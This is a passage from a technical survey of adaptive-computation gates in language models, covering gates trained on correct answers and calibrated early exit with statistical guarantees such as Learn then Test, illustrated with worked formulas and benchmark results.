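DIAL didn't always learn the right amount of computation. On Plancraft, where simulations lower performance, it still ran some and scored 6.5 points below an agent that ran none. On FEVER, its success rate was well below that of always simulating, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports the rate for always simulating as 59.8% in one place and 99.8% in another.

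DIAL's advantage may also come less from the direction of entropy than from the other features. Li and colleagues measured how often each signal ranked a state where simulations helped above one where they didn't. In the four environments with enough data, entropy alone did so 50% to 56% of the time, where 50% is chance, and the best single signal did so 74% to 90% of the time. In most environments, the step count was more informative than entropy in either direction.

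### Uncertainty about wording

Entropy can also mislead a gate because it measures uncertainty about the next token, which may be unrelated to the solution. In *AutoCRAT*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the FlexiDepth group) built a small controller that adjusts how long a model reasons and how randomly it samples. At the end of a sentence or reasoning step, the controller receives signals including the entropy, the probabilities of the most likely tokens and the share of the budget already used. It then picks a limit from 0 to 4,096 reasoning tokens.

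In one programming problem, the model had to determine whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given distance. It soon found a correct method, comparing every pair, but then kept reconsidering equivalent ways to write the comparison, such as nested loops or a function that lists the pairs. Entropy stayed high, so the controller kept the budget large, and the model used more tokens on planning that didn't change the program.

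If a model gives two equivalent wordings a probability of 0.5 each, the entropy is 0.69 nats even though the solution is certain. Semantic entropy would be zero here because it groups outputs that mean the same thing, or programs that behave the same way, before measuring the spread. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that semantic entropy tracked the correctness of programs much better than token entropy did. But measuring it requires generating several complete programs, which may take more computation than the gate would save.

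The controller can also make the opposite error. On an algebra problem, the model made a mistake while isolating a square root and continued fluently from it. Entropy was low, so the controller cut the budget, and the model had too little left to check its work. Confident errors are common in code as well. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) compared the entropy of correct and incorrect programs from OpenCoder and found that the two distributions overlapped substantially.

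AutoCRAT's developers chose these two cases as examples, so they don't show how often either error happens. On Qwen3-8B, the controller cut average token use across six benchmarks from 1,949 to 880 per problem and raised accuracy from 75.8% to 77.8%. It also used 37% to 43% fewer tokens on two benchmarks that weren't in its training data, with slightly higher accuracy. The controller learned from both the correctness and the length of finished answers and still made these errors, so a better training signal doesn't by itself prevent errors when the inputs are ambiguous.

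### Difficulty and the value of more computation

Difficulty is how likely a model is to fail with the computation it has already done. The value of more computation is how much it would improve the result, minus a penalty for the compute used. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) traces this idea to work by Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald in 1991 and notes that equally difficult problems can justify opposite decisions about whether to keep computing. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving each of two problems. If more reasoning would raise the chance to 70% on one and 41% on the other, a gate that measures only difficulty will treat them alike.

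Difficulty can still be a useful guide when the tasks are similar. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that using 15 to 20 times the computation of a single chain of reasoning raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. The easy tasks had little room to improve because the models already solved 94.4% of them. Medium and hard tasks gained almost equally, even though their initial accuracies were 53.0% and 8.4%. In this case, a gate could safely save computation on the easy tasks, but there was little reason to give hard tasks more computation than medium ones based on difficulty.

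Measuring the value of extra compute directly requires trying both options, with and without it. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* proposes giving models random reasoning budgets and measuring how accuracy changes, much as DIAL uses coin flips to find where simulations help. A similar experiment for PonderTTT would randomly choose which chunks of a programming task trigger an update, then run tests on the program the model writes.

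## Gates trained on correct answers instead of likelihood

Engineers can also train a gate on whether the answer is right. Direct supervision gives the gate the decision it should have made, as SafeDepth's search did for safe answers. Reinforcement learning on an outcome reward gives it only a score for the finished answer. Both methods need questions with checkable answers.

### Searching for layer paths that keep the answer right

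*Dr.LLM* (Heakl, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) adds a small router to every layer of a frozen model. Each router skips its layer, runs it once or runs it twice, with one choice per question rather than per token.

The labels come from a search that takes place before training. For each question, the search edits the list of layers, lets the model answer with that list and compares the result with the known answer. It may skip up to two layers in a row and repeat any layer once. Monte Carlo tree search, which spends more tries on edits that have worked so far, ranks the candidate paths by

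Q/v + 1.8 √(ln V / v) − 3 |π|/L.

Here Q/v is the average reward over the v tries that passed through the path, V is the number of tries that passed through its parent, and |π|/L is the path's length relative to the full model. The middle term favours paths that the search has rarely tried. In a 32-layer model, each extra layer lowers the score by 0.094, so adding about eleven layers lowers it as much as going from always succeeding to always failing. But length affects only which paths the search tries, and a path becomes a label only if it gives the correct answer.

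Heakl and colleagues allowed at most 50 tries per question and collected 4,000 paths from ARC and from DART, a set of maths problems at five levels of difficulty. This took 961,000 forward passes, or about 240 per path. Roughly 30% of the paths turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the others kept a right answer while using fewer layers.

About 90% of the decisions are to run the layer once, so a router could match most labels by never skipping. The training loss for each decision is therefore

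−α(1 − p)² ln p,

where p is the probability the router gives to the labelled action and α is larger for rarer actions. The squared factor is 0.01 when p is 0.9 and 0.25 when p is 0.5, so training concentrates on decisions the router still gets wrong. The likelihood of text doesn't appear in this loss at all.

Dr.LLM's routers raised accuracy on new questions from ARC and DART by an average of 2.25 points across six models, but they saved little computation. On DART, they cut the number of layer executions by 0.8% to 3.4%. That is hard to reconcile with the 15.3% cut in generation time that Heakl and colleagues report for 1,000-token outputs. Dr.LLM is better evidence that correctness labels improve a gate's choices than that they allow large savings in computation.

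On eight other benchmarks with unfamiliar questions, the routers lowered average accuracy by 0.85 points. The result depended on how similar the questions were to the training data. Across four models, accuracy rose by 0.4 points on GSM8K but fell by 3.1 on AGIEval, a collection of exam questions. Heakl and colleagues scored most of these benchmarks by likelihood, so the tests could have missed some damage to written answers.

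A gate trained on good labels also needs the right inputs. When the routers on a small Llama model received the question's initial embeddings instead of each layer's current hidden state, accuracy on DART fell to 30.0%, below the 35.2% of the model without routers.

Some of the labels probably reflect luck. On a four-option question, an edit that changes a wrong answer at random will produce the right one a third of the time, and the search has up to 50 tries. But the gains on new questions suggest that enough of the labels were meaningful.

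### Labels for missing facts

In *From Lossy to Verified*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026; not the Ouro group) trained a gate on a signal closer to factual accuracy than likelihood is. Their system, TierMem, answers questions about long past conversations, which it stores both as short summaries and as a complete record. A summary might reduce a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which doesn't help someone asking whether a snack is safe. The gate reads the question and the retrieved summaries, then either answers from them or escalates to the complete record, which takes many more tokens.

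Zhu and colleagues use a language model as a judge to label the training questions. The judge receives the correct answer and decides whether the summaries state it explicitly. It also checks the answer that the system gives after reading the complete record. The label is "answer" if the summaries are sufficient, and "escalate" if they aren't but the complete record leads to the right answer. Zhu and colleagues drop questions on which both the summaries and the complete record fail, so "escalate" marks only questions where the summaries lost a needed fact, not those that more reading wouldn't have solved.

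The gate first learns to imitate the GPT-5 routing decisions that agree with the labels. It then trains with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. The reward is 1.0 for a correct outcome and −1.5 for a wrong one, minus 0.1 for escalating and a further 0.4 if the escalation was unnecessary.

The paper describes the accuracy term in two ways. In the main text, the term rewards a correct answer. An unnecessary escalation then scores 0.5 and a necessary one 0.9, while answering from the summaries scores 1.0 if they are sufficient and −1.5 if they aren't. With these scores, the gate should escalate when the chance that the summaries are insufficient exceeds 17%. In the appendix, the term rewards a correct routing decision. An unnecessary escalation would then score −2.0, which would raise the threshold to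 56%, so the gate would accept a much higher risk of missing facts.

The table shows results, in per cent, on LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations. For questions that needed the complete record, the last column shows the percentage that the gate escalated.

| Method | Accuracy | Questions escalated | Needed escalations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5 | 0 | – |
| Supervised gate | 83.1 | 38.2 | 65.8 |
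| Supervised gate with GRPO | 85.1 | 39.0 | 71.7 |
| Always the complete record | 87.3 | 100 | 100 |

Reinforcement learning added two points of accuracy with almost no extra escalation, so the gate got better at choosing which questions to escalate. Counting the tokens the gate itself reads, the system used 46% fewer input tokens than one that always consults the record. The paper's headline figure of 54.1% leaves those tokens out.

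The training questions came from a different benchmark, so the evaluation also tests the gate under distribution shift. On LoCoMo, the gate closed 81% of the gap between using only summaries and always using the complete record. On LongMemEval, which has longer histories, it closed 57%. On LongMemEval's questions about facts that had changed, it scored 74.4%, slightly below the 75.6% for summaries alone and well below the 84.6% for the complete record. An outdated summary can look complete, which may be why the gate failed to escalate.

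### Rewarding the finished answer

In *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?*, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both supervision and outcome rewards to train a gate that rejects bad reasoning steps. A frozen model writes passages of up to 2,048 tokens. The gate, a small set of extra weights in the same model, accepts or rejects each passage, and the model rewrites rejected passages from the same starting point.

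The supervised labels depend on recoverability, the chance that the frozen model will reach the right answer from a given point. Xiong and colleagues estimate it from up to 16 continuations. If recoverability is 0.8 at the start of a problem, the threshold is 70% of that, or 0.56. The first step after which recoverability is clearly below the threshold gets the label "reject", and earlier steps after which it is clearly above the threshold get "accept". Later steps get no label, because the rejected step had already lowered their recoverability. When Xiong and colleagues also labelled later steps below the threshold "reject", final accuracy fell from 64.6% to 57.1%.

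In the second stage, the model makes several complete attempts at each problem with the gate in place. The reward R is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. Each attempt's advantage A is its reward minus the group's average, and the loss is

−(1/N) × sum over attempts of [A × sum of ln ρ(u)].

N is the number of gate decisions in the group, and ρ(u) is the probability the gate gave to its decision u. This is REINFORCE with GRPO's group average as the baseline. GRPO normally also divides the advantages by the group's standard deviation. Xiong and colleagues avoid this because it gives extra weight to groups with very few right or very few wrong answers.

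They use groups of eight, but a group of four is enough to show the calculation.

| Attempt | Gate decisions | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | accept, reject, accept | 1 | +0.75 |
| 2 | accept, accept | 0 | −0.25 |
| 3 | reject, accept, accept | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4 | accept, accept | 0 | −0.25 |

Suppose the gate had an 80% chance of accepting at each of the ten decisions. The derivative of ln ρ(u) with respect to the gate's raw score is the decision (1 for accept, 0 for reject) minus 0.8, the same factor as in Bengio and colleagues' estimator. Before multiplying by the learning rate, the update to the score for the rejection in attempt 1 is 0.75 × (0 − 0.8)/10 = −0.06, which makes the gate more likely to reject a similar step. The update for each acceptance in that attempt is +0.015.

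The rejection in attempt 3 gets an update of +0.02, which makes the gate less likely to reject a similar step. This happens even if the rejected step was bad and a later mistake made the answer wrong. If all four attempts had been right, or all four wrong, every advantage would be zero and the gate would learn nothing from the problem.

On five sets of competition maths problems, Qwen3-14B averaged 54.5% without a gate, 60.0% with the supervised gate and 64.6% after the gate was also trained with reinforcement learning. Part of the second gain came from more rewriting, which raised the number of generated tokens from 1.12 to 1.21 times the ungated model's. When the gate trained with reinforcement learning was set to reject less often, it scored 61.0% with 1.10 times the tokens and 62.1% with 1.14 times, so at equal computation reinforcement learning added only one or two points to the supervised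 gate's score.

Xiong and colleagues also tested rejecting steps at random and rewriting steps in which the model had low confidence. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | No gate | Random rejection | Low-confidence rule | Trained gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5 | 54.5 | 58.2 | 64.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1 | 20.9 | 22.9 | 30.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 66.8 |

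The gate trained on correct answers beat the low-confidence rule, the closest thing here to a likelihood-based gate, by 6 to 8 points. The rule used almost no extra tokens, so the budgets weren't equal, but on Qwen the trained gate scored 60.3% with only 7% more tokens than the ungated model. On gpt-oss-20b, random rejection achieved about a third of the trained gate's improvement. All the training and test problems were competition maths, so the results don't show whether the gate would work on other subjects.

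### Charging for computation without losing accuracy

An outcome reward usually needs a charge for computation, since otherwise a gate has no reason to save any. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CODA*, make the charge depend on how hard a question is. CODA has no separate gate. The whole model learns when to stop reasoning, and its reward for an answer is

r × [1 + 0.2 × (w_hard − w_easy) × s],

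where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and s rises from 0 to 1 with the answer's length relative to others in its group. The weight w_easy is positive only when more than 75% of the group's answers are correct, and w_hard only when fewer than 25% are.

Suppose 15 of 16 attempts are correct. Then w_easy is 0.75, and a correct answer earns 0.865 if it is long (s = 0.9) and 0.985 if it is short (s = 0.1). If only two attempts are correct, w_hard is 0.5, and the long answer earns 1.09 while the short one earns 1.01. A wrong answer earns nothing at any length. When Wu and colleagues also rewarded length in wrong answers, the model wrote longer answers without becoming more accurate.

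With an 8-billion-parameter model, CODA averaged 65.6% on eight benchmarks and used 16% fewer tokens than ordinary GRPO, which averaged 65.5%. Most of the savings came from easy problems. A simple length penalty saved more tokens but lowered accuracy to 64.4%. Although trained only on maths, CODA matched GRPO on commonsense questions with 76% fewer tokens and on graduate-level science questions with 40% fewer. Wu and colleagues also report that CODA remained effective when models were trained on only easy or only hard problems. Both CODA and its GRPO baseline learned from correct answers, so the comparison doesn't show how a likelihood reward would have done.

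Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Decoding*, use a true gate. They work with diffusion language models, which fill in a block of text over several rounds and can settle many tokens at once. A small controller decides which tokens are final and how much of the block still needs computation. A wrong result earns nothing, and a correct one earns

[max(0, 1 − e/η)]^α,

where e is the computation used, relative to the same model without the controller, and η and α are settings.

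Unlike the Skip-Gate's PPO reward, this reward never gives a wrong answer more than a right one, however much computation the wrong answer saves. But training can still lower average accuracy to save computation. If η is 2 and α is 1, a policy that answers 70% of questions correctly with full computation earns an average of 0.35. One that answers 60% correctly with 60% of the computation earns 0.42, so the reward favors the less accurate policy. The values of η and α determine how much accuracy can be lost for a given saving, just as λ does in a likelihood loss.

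Zhao and colleagues report little loss of accuracy. With one model, the controller cut computation by 25% to 43% on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose by up to 4.4 points on four of them and fell by 0.4 on the other. With a second model, it cut computation by up to 68%, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points on the benchmark where it cut the most. For tool calls, they trained the controller on one half of a benchmark and tested it on the other half. They report no test of a trained controller on tasks unlike those it trained on.

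### One reward for thousands of decisions

Credit assignment means working out which decisions caused a result. In the group of four attempts, every decision in an attempt had the same advantage, whether it saved the answer or made no difference. Xiong and colleagues' gate makes about 11 decisions per problem, whereas a gate on 16 layers would make 3,200 while the model writes a 200-token answer.

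Measuring each decision separately is rarely practical. To detect a difference δ between two success rates near μ, with an 80% chance of finding it, one needs about

2 × 2.8² × μ(1 − μ)/δ²

continuations on each side. For a step that changes the chance of success from around 50% by five percentage points, that is about 1,600. For half a point, which may still be generous for one skipped layer at one token, it is about 160,000. With 16 continuations, Xiong and colleagues could distinguish only 2% to 24% of the changes between neighbouring steps from noise.

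Reinforcement learning doesn't need to determine the effect of each decision separately, because a gate uses the same parameters for all of them and learns from the average effect of similar decisions. When the reward is for correct answers, that average measures the effect on correctness rather than likelihood. In the earlier date example, the reward would reflect the full loss of accuracy, though it wouldn't identify the two tokens responsible.

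Credit assignment is easier when a gate makes fewer decisions. TierMem's gate and each of Dr.LLM's routers make one decision per question. SafeDepth's search tests decisions one at a time, so it would take a lot of compute if it had to test every skip in a long answer.

### Right answers from bad steps

Rewarding the final answer can also train a gate to accept faulty reasoning. Suppose a step contains a wrong sum, but the model corrects the mistake and reaches the right answer in 14 of 16 continuations. Recoverability stays high, so the supervised label is "accept". This matters little when only the answer is needed, but someone checking a proof or a medical calculation would want the gate to reject the step.

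CODA's results include only an indirect check on reasoning. On two sets of difficult competition problems, 93.8% of its answers contained words that suggest the model was reconsidering its work, such as "double-check", compared with 94.6% for GRPO. CODA is therefore unlikely to have saved tokens by dropping such checks, but a model can write these words without checking anything, so measuring soundness would require grading the reasoning steps.

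The rule for judging an answer correct can also be too lenient. On questions that require searching several documents, Zhao and colleagues count an answer as correct if it contains the known answer, so one that named two possible dates could pass if either was right. Most of DiffSkip's GSM8K answers were correct but stuck in a loop, and a reward for correctness alone would have treated them as successes. A penalty for computation would discourage the loops, as would SafeDepth's rule against degenerate answers.

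### When a judge or a rule supplies the label

TierMem's labels depend on a language model's judgement, so they are still a proxy for correctness. Zhu and colleagues limit the risk of wrong labels by giving the judge the correct answer and instructing it to reject the summaries if there is any doubt. Its task is then closer to reading comprehension than to recalling facts. If the judge still makes systematic errors, the gate will learn them, and a test that uses a similar judge may not reveal them.

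Jin, Tanno and colleagues (2026) discuss a more direct form of the problem in *Confidence-Guided Self-Refinement*. Their controller, CoRefine, reads 16 averages of the model's token-level confidence over an attempt, then either halts or asks the model to recheck its reasoning or try a different approach. In training, correct attempts are labelled "halt". Wrong attempts are labelled with the action that later led to a right answer, if the records contain one. Otherwise, a rule chooses between rechecking and a new approach based on how confidence changed. In these cases, the controller learns to predict from confidence a label that was itself computed from confidence.

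Jin and colleagues argue that this isn't circular, because verified answers determine when to halt and records of repeated attempts show which actions worked. This defends the halting decision well, but it is a weaker defence of the other two actions. Between 67% and 72% of attempts were correct, and about 60% of the data had no record of later attempts. If attempts with and without such records were equally likely to be wrong, the confidence rule supplied nearly a fifth of all labels. Jin and colleagues also say that a network can tolerate label noise that isn't systematically biased, but errors from a fixed rule are systematic. The controller's validation accuracy of 83% to 84% partly measures how well it reproduces that rule.

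Final answers give a fairer test of halting. In a version of CoRefine that explores several attempts as a tree, a majority of attempts voted to halt on 94 of 120 problems, and the final answer was right on 87 of those (92.6%). On HMMT25, the hardest of the four competitions, 80.0% of such answers were right. The controller recognises many correct answers, but Jin and colleagues overstate this by saying that it never accepts wrong ones prematurely.

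Correct labels also didn't prevent distribution shift. One version of the controller halted after the first attempt on every problem, even though about a quarter of its labels were to try again. Its training data included many later attempts, in which confidence is lower, so an ordinary first attempt looked unusually confident. An earlier version had seemed better, with 88% validation accuracy, because its inputs accidentally revealed the labels.

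Jin and colleagues later retrained CoRefine for 205 biology questions with an option to decline to answer. The Qwen model alone declined so often that it got 3.4% right, and CoRefine raised this to 16.3%. But the controller had trained on attempts at the same 205 questions, and the follow-up prompts removed the option to decline, so the gain is weak evidence of how well the controller transfers.

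Commercial routers can be trained on a mix of correctness and weaker signals. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, the router that chose between a fast model and a reasoning model learned from measured correctness, as well as from when users switched models and which responses they preferred. The two user signals help only when users can judge the answer. A user who doesn't know the right date has no reason to switch models after reading a wrong one, and may prefer a fluent answer to a hesitant one. How well such a router protects factual accuracy therefore depends on how much weight measured correctness has in training.

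### Rewards for valid structure and true statements

Structural validity is the easier of the two to reward, because a parser can check every output. In the earlier JSON example, only 37% of the gated model's files were valid. At that rate, about 97% of groups of eight attempts would contain both valid and invalid files and so provide a training signal. If 99% of files were valid, only about 8% of groups would. An outcome reward therefore provides less training signal as the gate's errors become rarer.

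The reward has to check that the required fields are present and their contents are correct, as well as that the output parses, because even an empty JSON object is valid. Zhao and colleagues come close to this with tool calls, where an official evaluator gives no credit for a call that is well formed but wrong.

A reward for factual accuracy needs a trusted source to check each claim against, and it must account for what the answer leaves out. If the reward is the share of claims that the source supports, an answer with only one claim, which is supported, scores 1.0, while a fuller answer with nine supported claims out of ten scores 0.9. The short answer also uses less computation, so the penalty on computation would strengthen this bias toward short answers. Counting how many of the required facts an answer contains would correct it.

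The reward should also be higher for admitting ignorance than for answering wrongly. Kalai and colleagues found that many tests discourage such admissions. If a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1.5, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 60%. The training questions must also cover the rare facts that users care about. Training a gate only on maths problems doesn't penalise it for skipping the layers needed to recall a birthday.

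## Calibrated early exit and the limits of its guarantees

Engineers can also leave a gate's training unchanged and use the quality of finished outputs only to set its threshold. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to do this for text generation. Its method, CALM, exits early once a confidence signal that takes little compute passes a threshold, and a statistical test on sample outputs determines how low that threshold can be. The resulting guarantee covers average quality and holds only if the sample resembles the requests the system later receives.

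### Confidence signals

Schuster and colleagues built CALM on T5, a model with an encoder that reads the input and an eight-layer decoder that writes the output. They tried three confidence signals. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens. The second is the cosine similarity between the hidden states before and after a layer, which is close to 1 when the layer has changed little. The third comes from a small classifier that predicts whether a layer's top token matches the final layer's.

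None of these signals depends on whether the output is right, and all of them can be high for a wrong date. CALM raises the threshold until errors are rare enough, but it doesn't give the gate better information.

Errors near the start of an output do more damage because more text follows them, so for summaries and translations, Schuster and colleagues used a threshold that falls as the output grows. They also calculated how much compute a perfect exit signal could save. When the model exited at the first layer whose top token matched the final layer's, it used an average of 1.53 layers per token. ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary, fell only from 38.32 to 38.24.

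### What the guarantee protects

CALM offers two kinds of guarantee. Textual consistency limits the average distance between the gated model's output and the full-compute model's. It needs no labels but, like the KL term in a training loss, it rewards copying the full model's mistakes. Risk consistency compares both outputs with reference answers and limits how much worse the gated model can be on average. This is closer to what users want, but it requires those references.

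Both guarantees cover only the measure the engineer chooses. Suppose an 82-token summary matches the full-compute model's except for a wrong two-token date. The overlap is 80/82, so the distance is 0.024. With a tolerance of 0.1, every summary could contain four such errors.

Kaplan's arithmetic tests show the danger of calibrating on tokens alone. On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a threshold of 0.30 was enough to make 90% of early tokens acceptable, yet the model solved only 10 of 60 problems even at 0.7. A test on finished answers would have rejected both thresholds. It would also reflect exposure bias, since the model would be continuing its own text.

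### Learn then Test

The procedure for choosing the threshold comes from *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). For each candidate threshold, the engineer starts from the hypothesis that the average error is above the tolerance. The engineer then runs the system on calibration examples and calculates a p-value, an upper limit on the chance of observing an error this low if the hypothesis were true. The threshold passes if the p-value is no higher than an allowed failure probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the simplest p-value, based on Hoeffding's inequality:

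p = exp(−2n(α − r)²),

where n is the number of examples, α is the tolerated error and r is the observed error, if it is below α. The formula works for any loss between 0 and 1.

Suppose the tolerated error is 5%, the observed error is 2% and the allowed failure probability is 5%. With 500 examples, p is exp(−0.9), or 0.41, so the threshold fails. With 2,000 examples and the same observed error, p is exp(−3.6), or 0.027, so it passes. At the same observed error, the threshold needs at least 1,665 examples to pass.

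Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it doesn't account for rare errors varying less from sample to sample than common ones. In practice, Schuster and colleagues used the tighter Hoeffding–Bentkus bound from *Learn then Test*. With 10 errors in 500 examples, this bound gives a p-value of about 0.001, so the threshold would pass after all.

Testing many thresholds increases the chance that a bad one passes by luck. CALM avoids this by starting with the highest threshold, moving down in steps and stopping at the first failure. It can certify a bad threshold only if the highest bad one passes its test, and the chance of that is at most 5%. If no threshold passes, CALM runs all the layers for every token.

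### Savings and measured quality

Schuster and colleagues tested CALM on summarizing news, translating English to French and answering questions about a supplied paragraph. The table shows results for the probability-gap signal under risk consistency. Quality is scored from 0 to 1, and the tolerance is the largest average drop in quality allowed.

| Task | Layers, tolerance 0.02 | Speed-up | Layers, tolerance 0.05 | Speed-up |
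|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 3.75 | 1.96× | 1.73 | 3.53× |
| Translation | 3.19 | 2.10× | 1.96 | 2.73× |
| Questions | 1.65 | 1.63× | 1.65 | 1.63× |

The measured quality loss stayed within the tolerance, often well below it. But the fastest setting for summaries doubled the decoder's arithmetic, because CALM calculated a probability for each of 32,128 tokens after every layer. This setting still ran faster because the hardware could calculate those probabilities while starting the next layer. The small classifier cut the arithmetic by a fifth and gave a speed-up of 2.09×.

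These tasks also suit early exit because much of their output can closely follow the source text. When CALM was run as a baseline on a small Llama model, few answers were correct.

### Smaller samples and longer reasoning

Schuster and colleagues used about 8,000 calibration examples. In *Fast yet Safe* (2024), Jazbec, Timans and colleagues repeated the summary and question-answering experiments with 100 and 1,000 calibration examples, and saved more computation under the same guarantee. Part of the gain comes from counting the improvement when an early exit beats the full-compute model, whereas CALM counts that improvement as zero. This makes calibration less cautious, but also lets better answers for some users offset worse answers for others.

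Jazbec and colleagues also use a weaker guarantee, which holds on average over possible calibration samples rather than for 95% of them. For an error between 0 and 1, a threshold passes if

(n × r + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

With 4 errors in 100 examples, the left side is 0.0495, so the threshold passes at a tolerance of 5%. Under Hoeffding's bound, 100 examples wouldn't be enough even with no errors. The weaker guarantee carries more risk that an unlucky sample produces a bad threshold, and it also assumes that average error falls steadily as the threshold rises. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a counterexample to a related guarantee, in which the error rises and falls repeatedly. Choosing the best threshold then gives lower error on the calibration examples than on new ones, even if both come from the same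 source.

Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, apply Learn then Test to reasoning models. Their system interrupts the reasoning at set points and prompts the model for a provisional answer. A question counts as lost if the model's early answer is wrong but its answer after full reasoning is correct. On one problem whose correct answer is 109, Qwen3-32B answered 99, 99, 112, 119 and 109 after 0, 128, 256, 384 and 512 tokens of reasoning. A rule that stopped as soon as two answers agreed would have returned 99.

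Across 15 combinations of model and task, a learned stopping rule saved 22.7% of tokens on average and a fixed token limit saved 20.5%, so most of the saving didn't need a learned rule. On maths problems with Qwen3, with lost questions limited to 5%, the learned rule lowered accuracy by 2.4 to 2.9 points.

Calibration has to cover the whole stopping rule, because separate guarantees for each exit don't guarantee the same accuracy for the whole system. Habib and Shihab (2026), in *Selection-Safe Conformal Early Exit*, study classifiers that return a set of possible answers at each exit. If each of four exits misses the right answer on a different 10% of inputs, a rule that stops at the first set with only one answer can be wrong 40% of the time. In their experiments, sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so only 81.4% of the time after early stopping.

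Calibrating one score for the whole path restored this to 90.1%, but raised the running time from 51% to 71% of the full model's. The method was of little use for generating text, where the average set contained more than 7,000 tokens. *CalexNet* (2025) describes a related error. Later exits receive only the harder inputs that earlier exits passed on, so calibrating them on all inputs makes them look more accurate than they are.

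### A minority above the tolerance

A valid guarantee on the overall error rate still allows poor results for some requests. Suppose 80% of requests have an error rate of 2% and the other 20% have a rate of 15%. The overall error rate is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 15% = 4.6%. With enough calibration data, the threshold passes at a tolerance of 5%, although a fifth of requests have errors at three times that rate. If the share of these requests grows to 24%, the overall rate reaches 5.1% and the guarantee fails, even though neither group's error rate has changed.

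Kaplan's thresholds suggest that such differences are common. To reach the same token-level fidelity, the 1.5-billion-parameter model needed a threshold of 0.89 for explanations in English and 0.98 for explanations of the same topics in Chinese. With a threshold calibrated mostly on English, the model would exit early too often in Chinese.

### When calibration data stop being exchangeable

Data are exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, so nobody could tell the calibration examples from the new requests by their content. Learn then Test assumes independent draws from one distribution, which are exchangeable. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Dong and colleagues calibrated a stopping policy on one benchmark and used it on another. In 18 of 44 pairs, the policy lost more than the permitted 5% of questions.

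Monitoring the system in use can help detect such changes, but the system's response can violate the monitor's assumption. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this in models that forecast numbers such as electricity demand. An adapter corrects each forecast using recent errors, and a monitor uses the same errors to detect when something has gone wrong. The monitor places imaginary bets against exchangeability, starting with a wealth of 1. If the errors are exchangeable, the chance that its wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%.

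In a simulation whose underlying process never changed, the monitor raised false alarms in all 60 runs when the adapter was still learning how noisy the data were. As that estimate settled, the error scores rose gradually, which looked like a change in the data. With the estimate fixed, the monitor raised alarms in only one to three runs. Shuffling the data first made them exchangeable but didn't prevent the false alarms while the adapter was learning.

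Reusing data caused the same problem. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so consecutive forecasts shared 95 of the 96 true values used to score them. In a controlled test, this overlap raised the number of runs with false alarms from 2 or 3 out of 60 to 58 or 59.

The adapter could also hide a real change by correcting for it. After a lasting shift, a detector using the unadapted model's errors raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs, while one using the adapter's errors never did. The response to an alarm sometimes did damage too. Forecasts went out of control in 60 of 450 runs with the full response, but in only one run without the step that reset part of the adapter.

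These experiments didn't involve language models. On real data, the unadapted models' errors also triggered the monitor, so adaptation wasn't the only cause. But an early-exit system that recalibrated itself could face a similar problem. It has the full-compute model's prediction only for tokens on which it didn't exit, which are the ones with low confidence. Adjusting the threshold using only these tokens would leave out the confident mistakes that are most important for calibration to catch.

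### Calibration by group

An engineer can protect known groups by giving each its own threshold. One version of Habib and Shihab's method remains valid when the shares of fixed groups change. In the earlier example, the group with a 15% error rate would need a higher threshold, and growth in its share would no longer break the guarantee.

Using a separate threshold for each kind of text can also save computation. In Kaplan's tests, a single threshold that was safe for all seven kinds let 22% of tokens in customer-service replies exit early. A threshold set for those replies let 57% exit early. Both figures rely on token-level fidelity, so they don't show that the replies stayed equally good.

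The main drawback of group thresholds is how much calibration data they need. With ten groups and a total failure probability of 5%, each group could be allowed 0.5%. Under Hoeffding's bound, a group with an observed error of 2% would need about 2,900 examples, or 29,000 for all ten. The tighter bound needs far fewer examples, but rare groups may still have too few. The system must also recognise which group a request belongs to. Group thresholds don't protect against a new group or a change within an existing one, such as customer complaints about a product that didn't exist at calibration time.

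### Recalibration on live traffic

Recalibration can restore the guarantee after a change. When Dong and colleagues recalibrated their policies on the new benchmark, the share of lost questions fell below 5% in all 44 pairs. For live systems, they propose periodically running both early exit and full reasoning on a labelled sample of requests, and recalibrating if too many questions are lost or the traffic changes.

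A new model also requires new calibration. *TERMINATOR* (2026) trained the same kind of stopping probe on two families of reasoning models and needed lower thresholds for Qwen3 than for Ministral, because Qwen3's probes gave lower confidence scores.

Auditing requires labels and extra computation, and small audits can miss a problem. If the true rate of lost questions rises to 8%, an audit of 100 requests will still find five or fewer about 18% of the time. Changes between audits go unnoticed, as do changes in groups too rare to appear in the sample. Each recalibration can also produce a bad threshold. If the chance is 5% each time, an engineer who recalibrates twenty times should allow for one bad threshold. The audit should choose requests at random, regardless of whether the system exited early.

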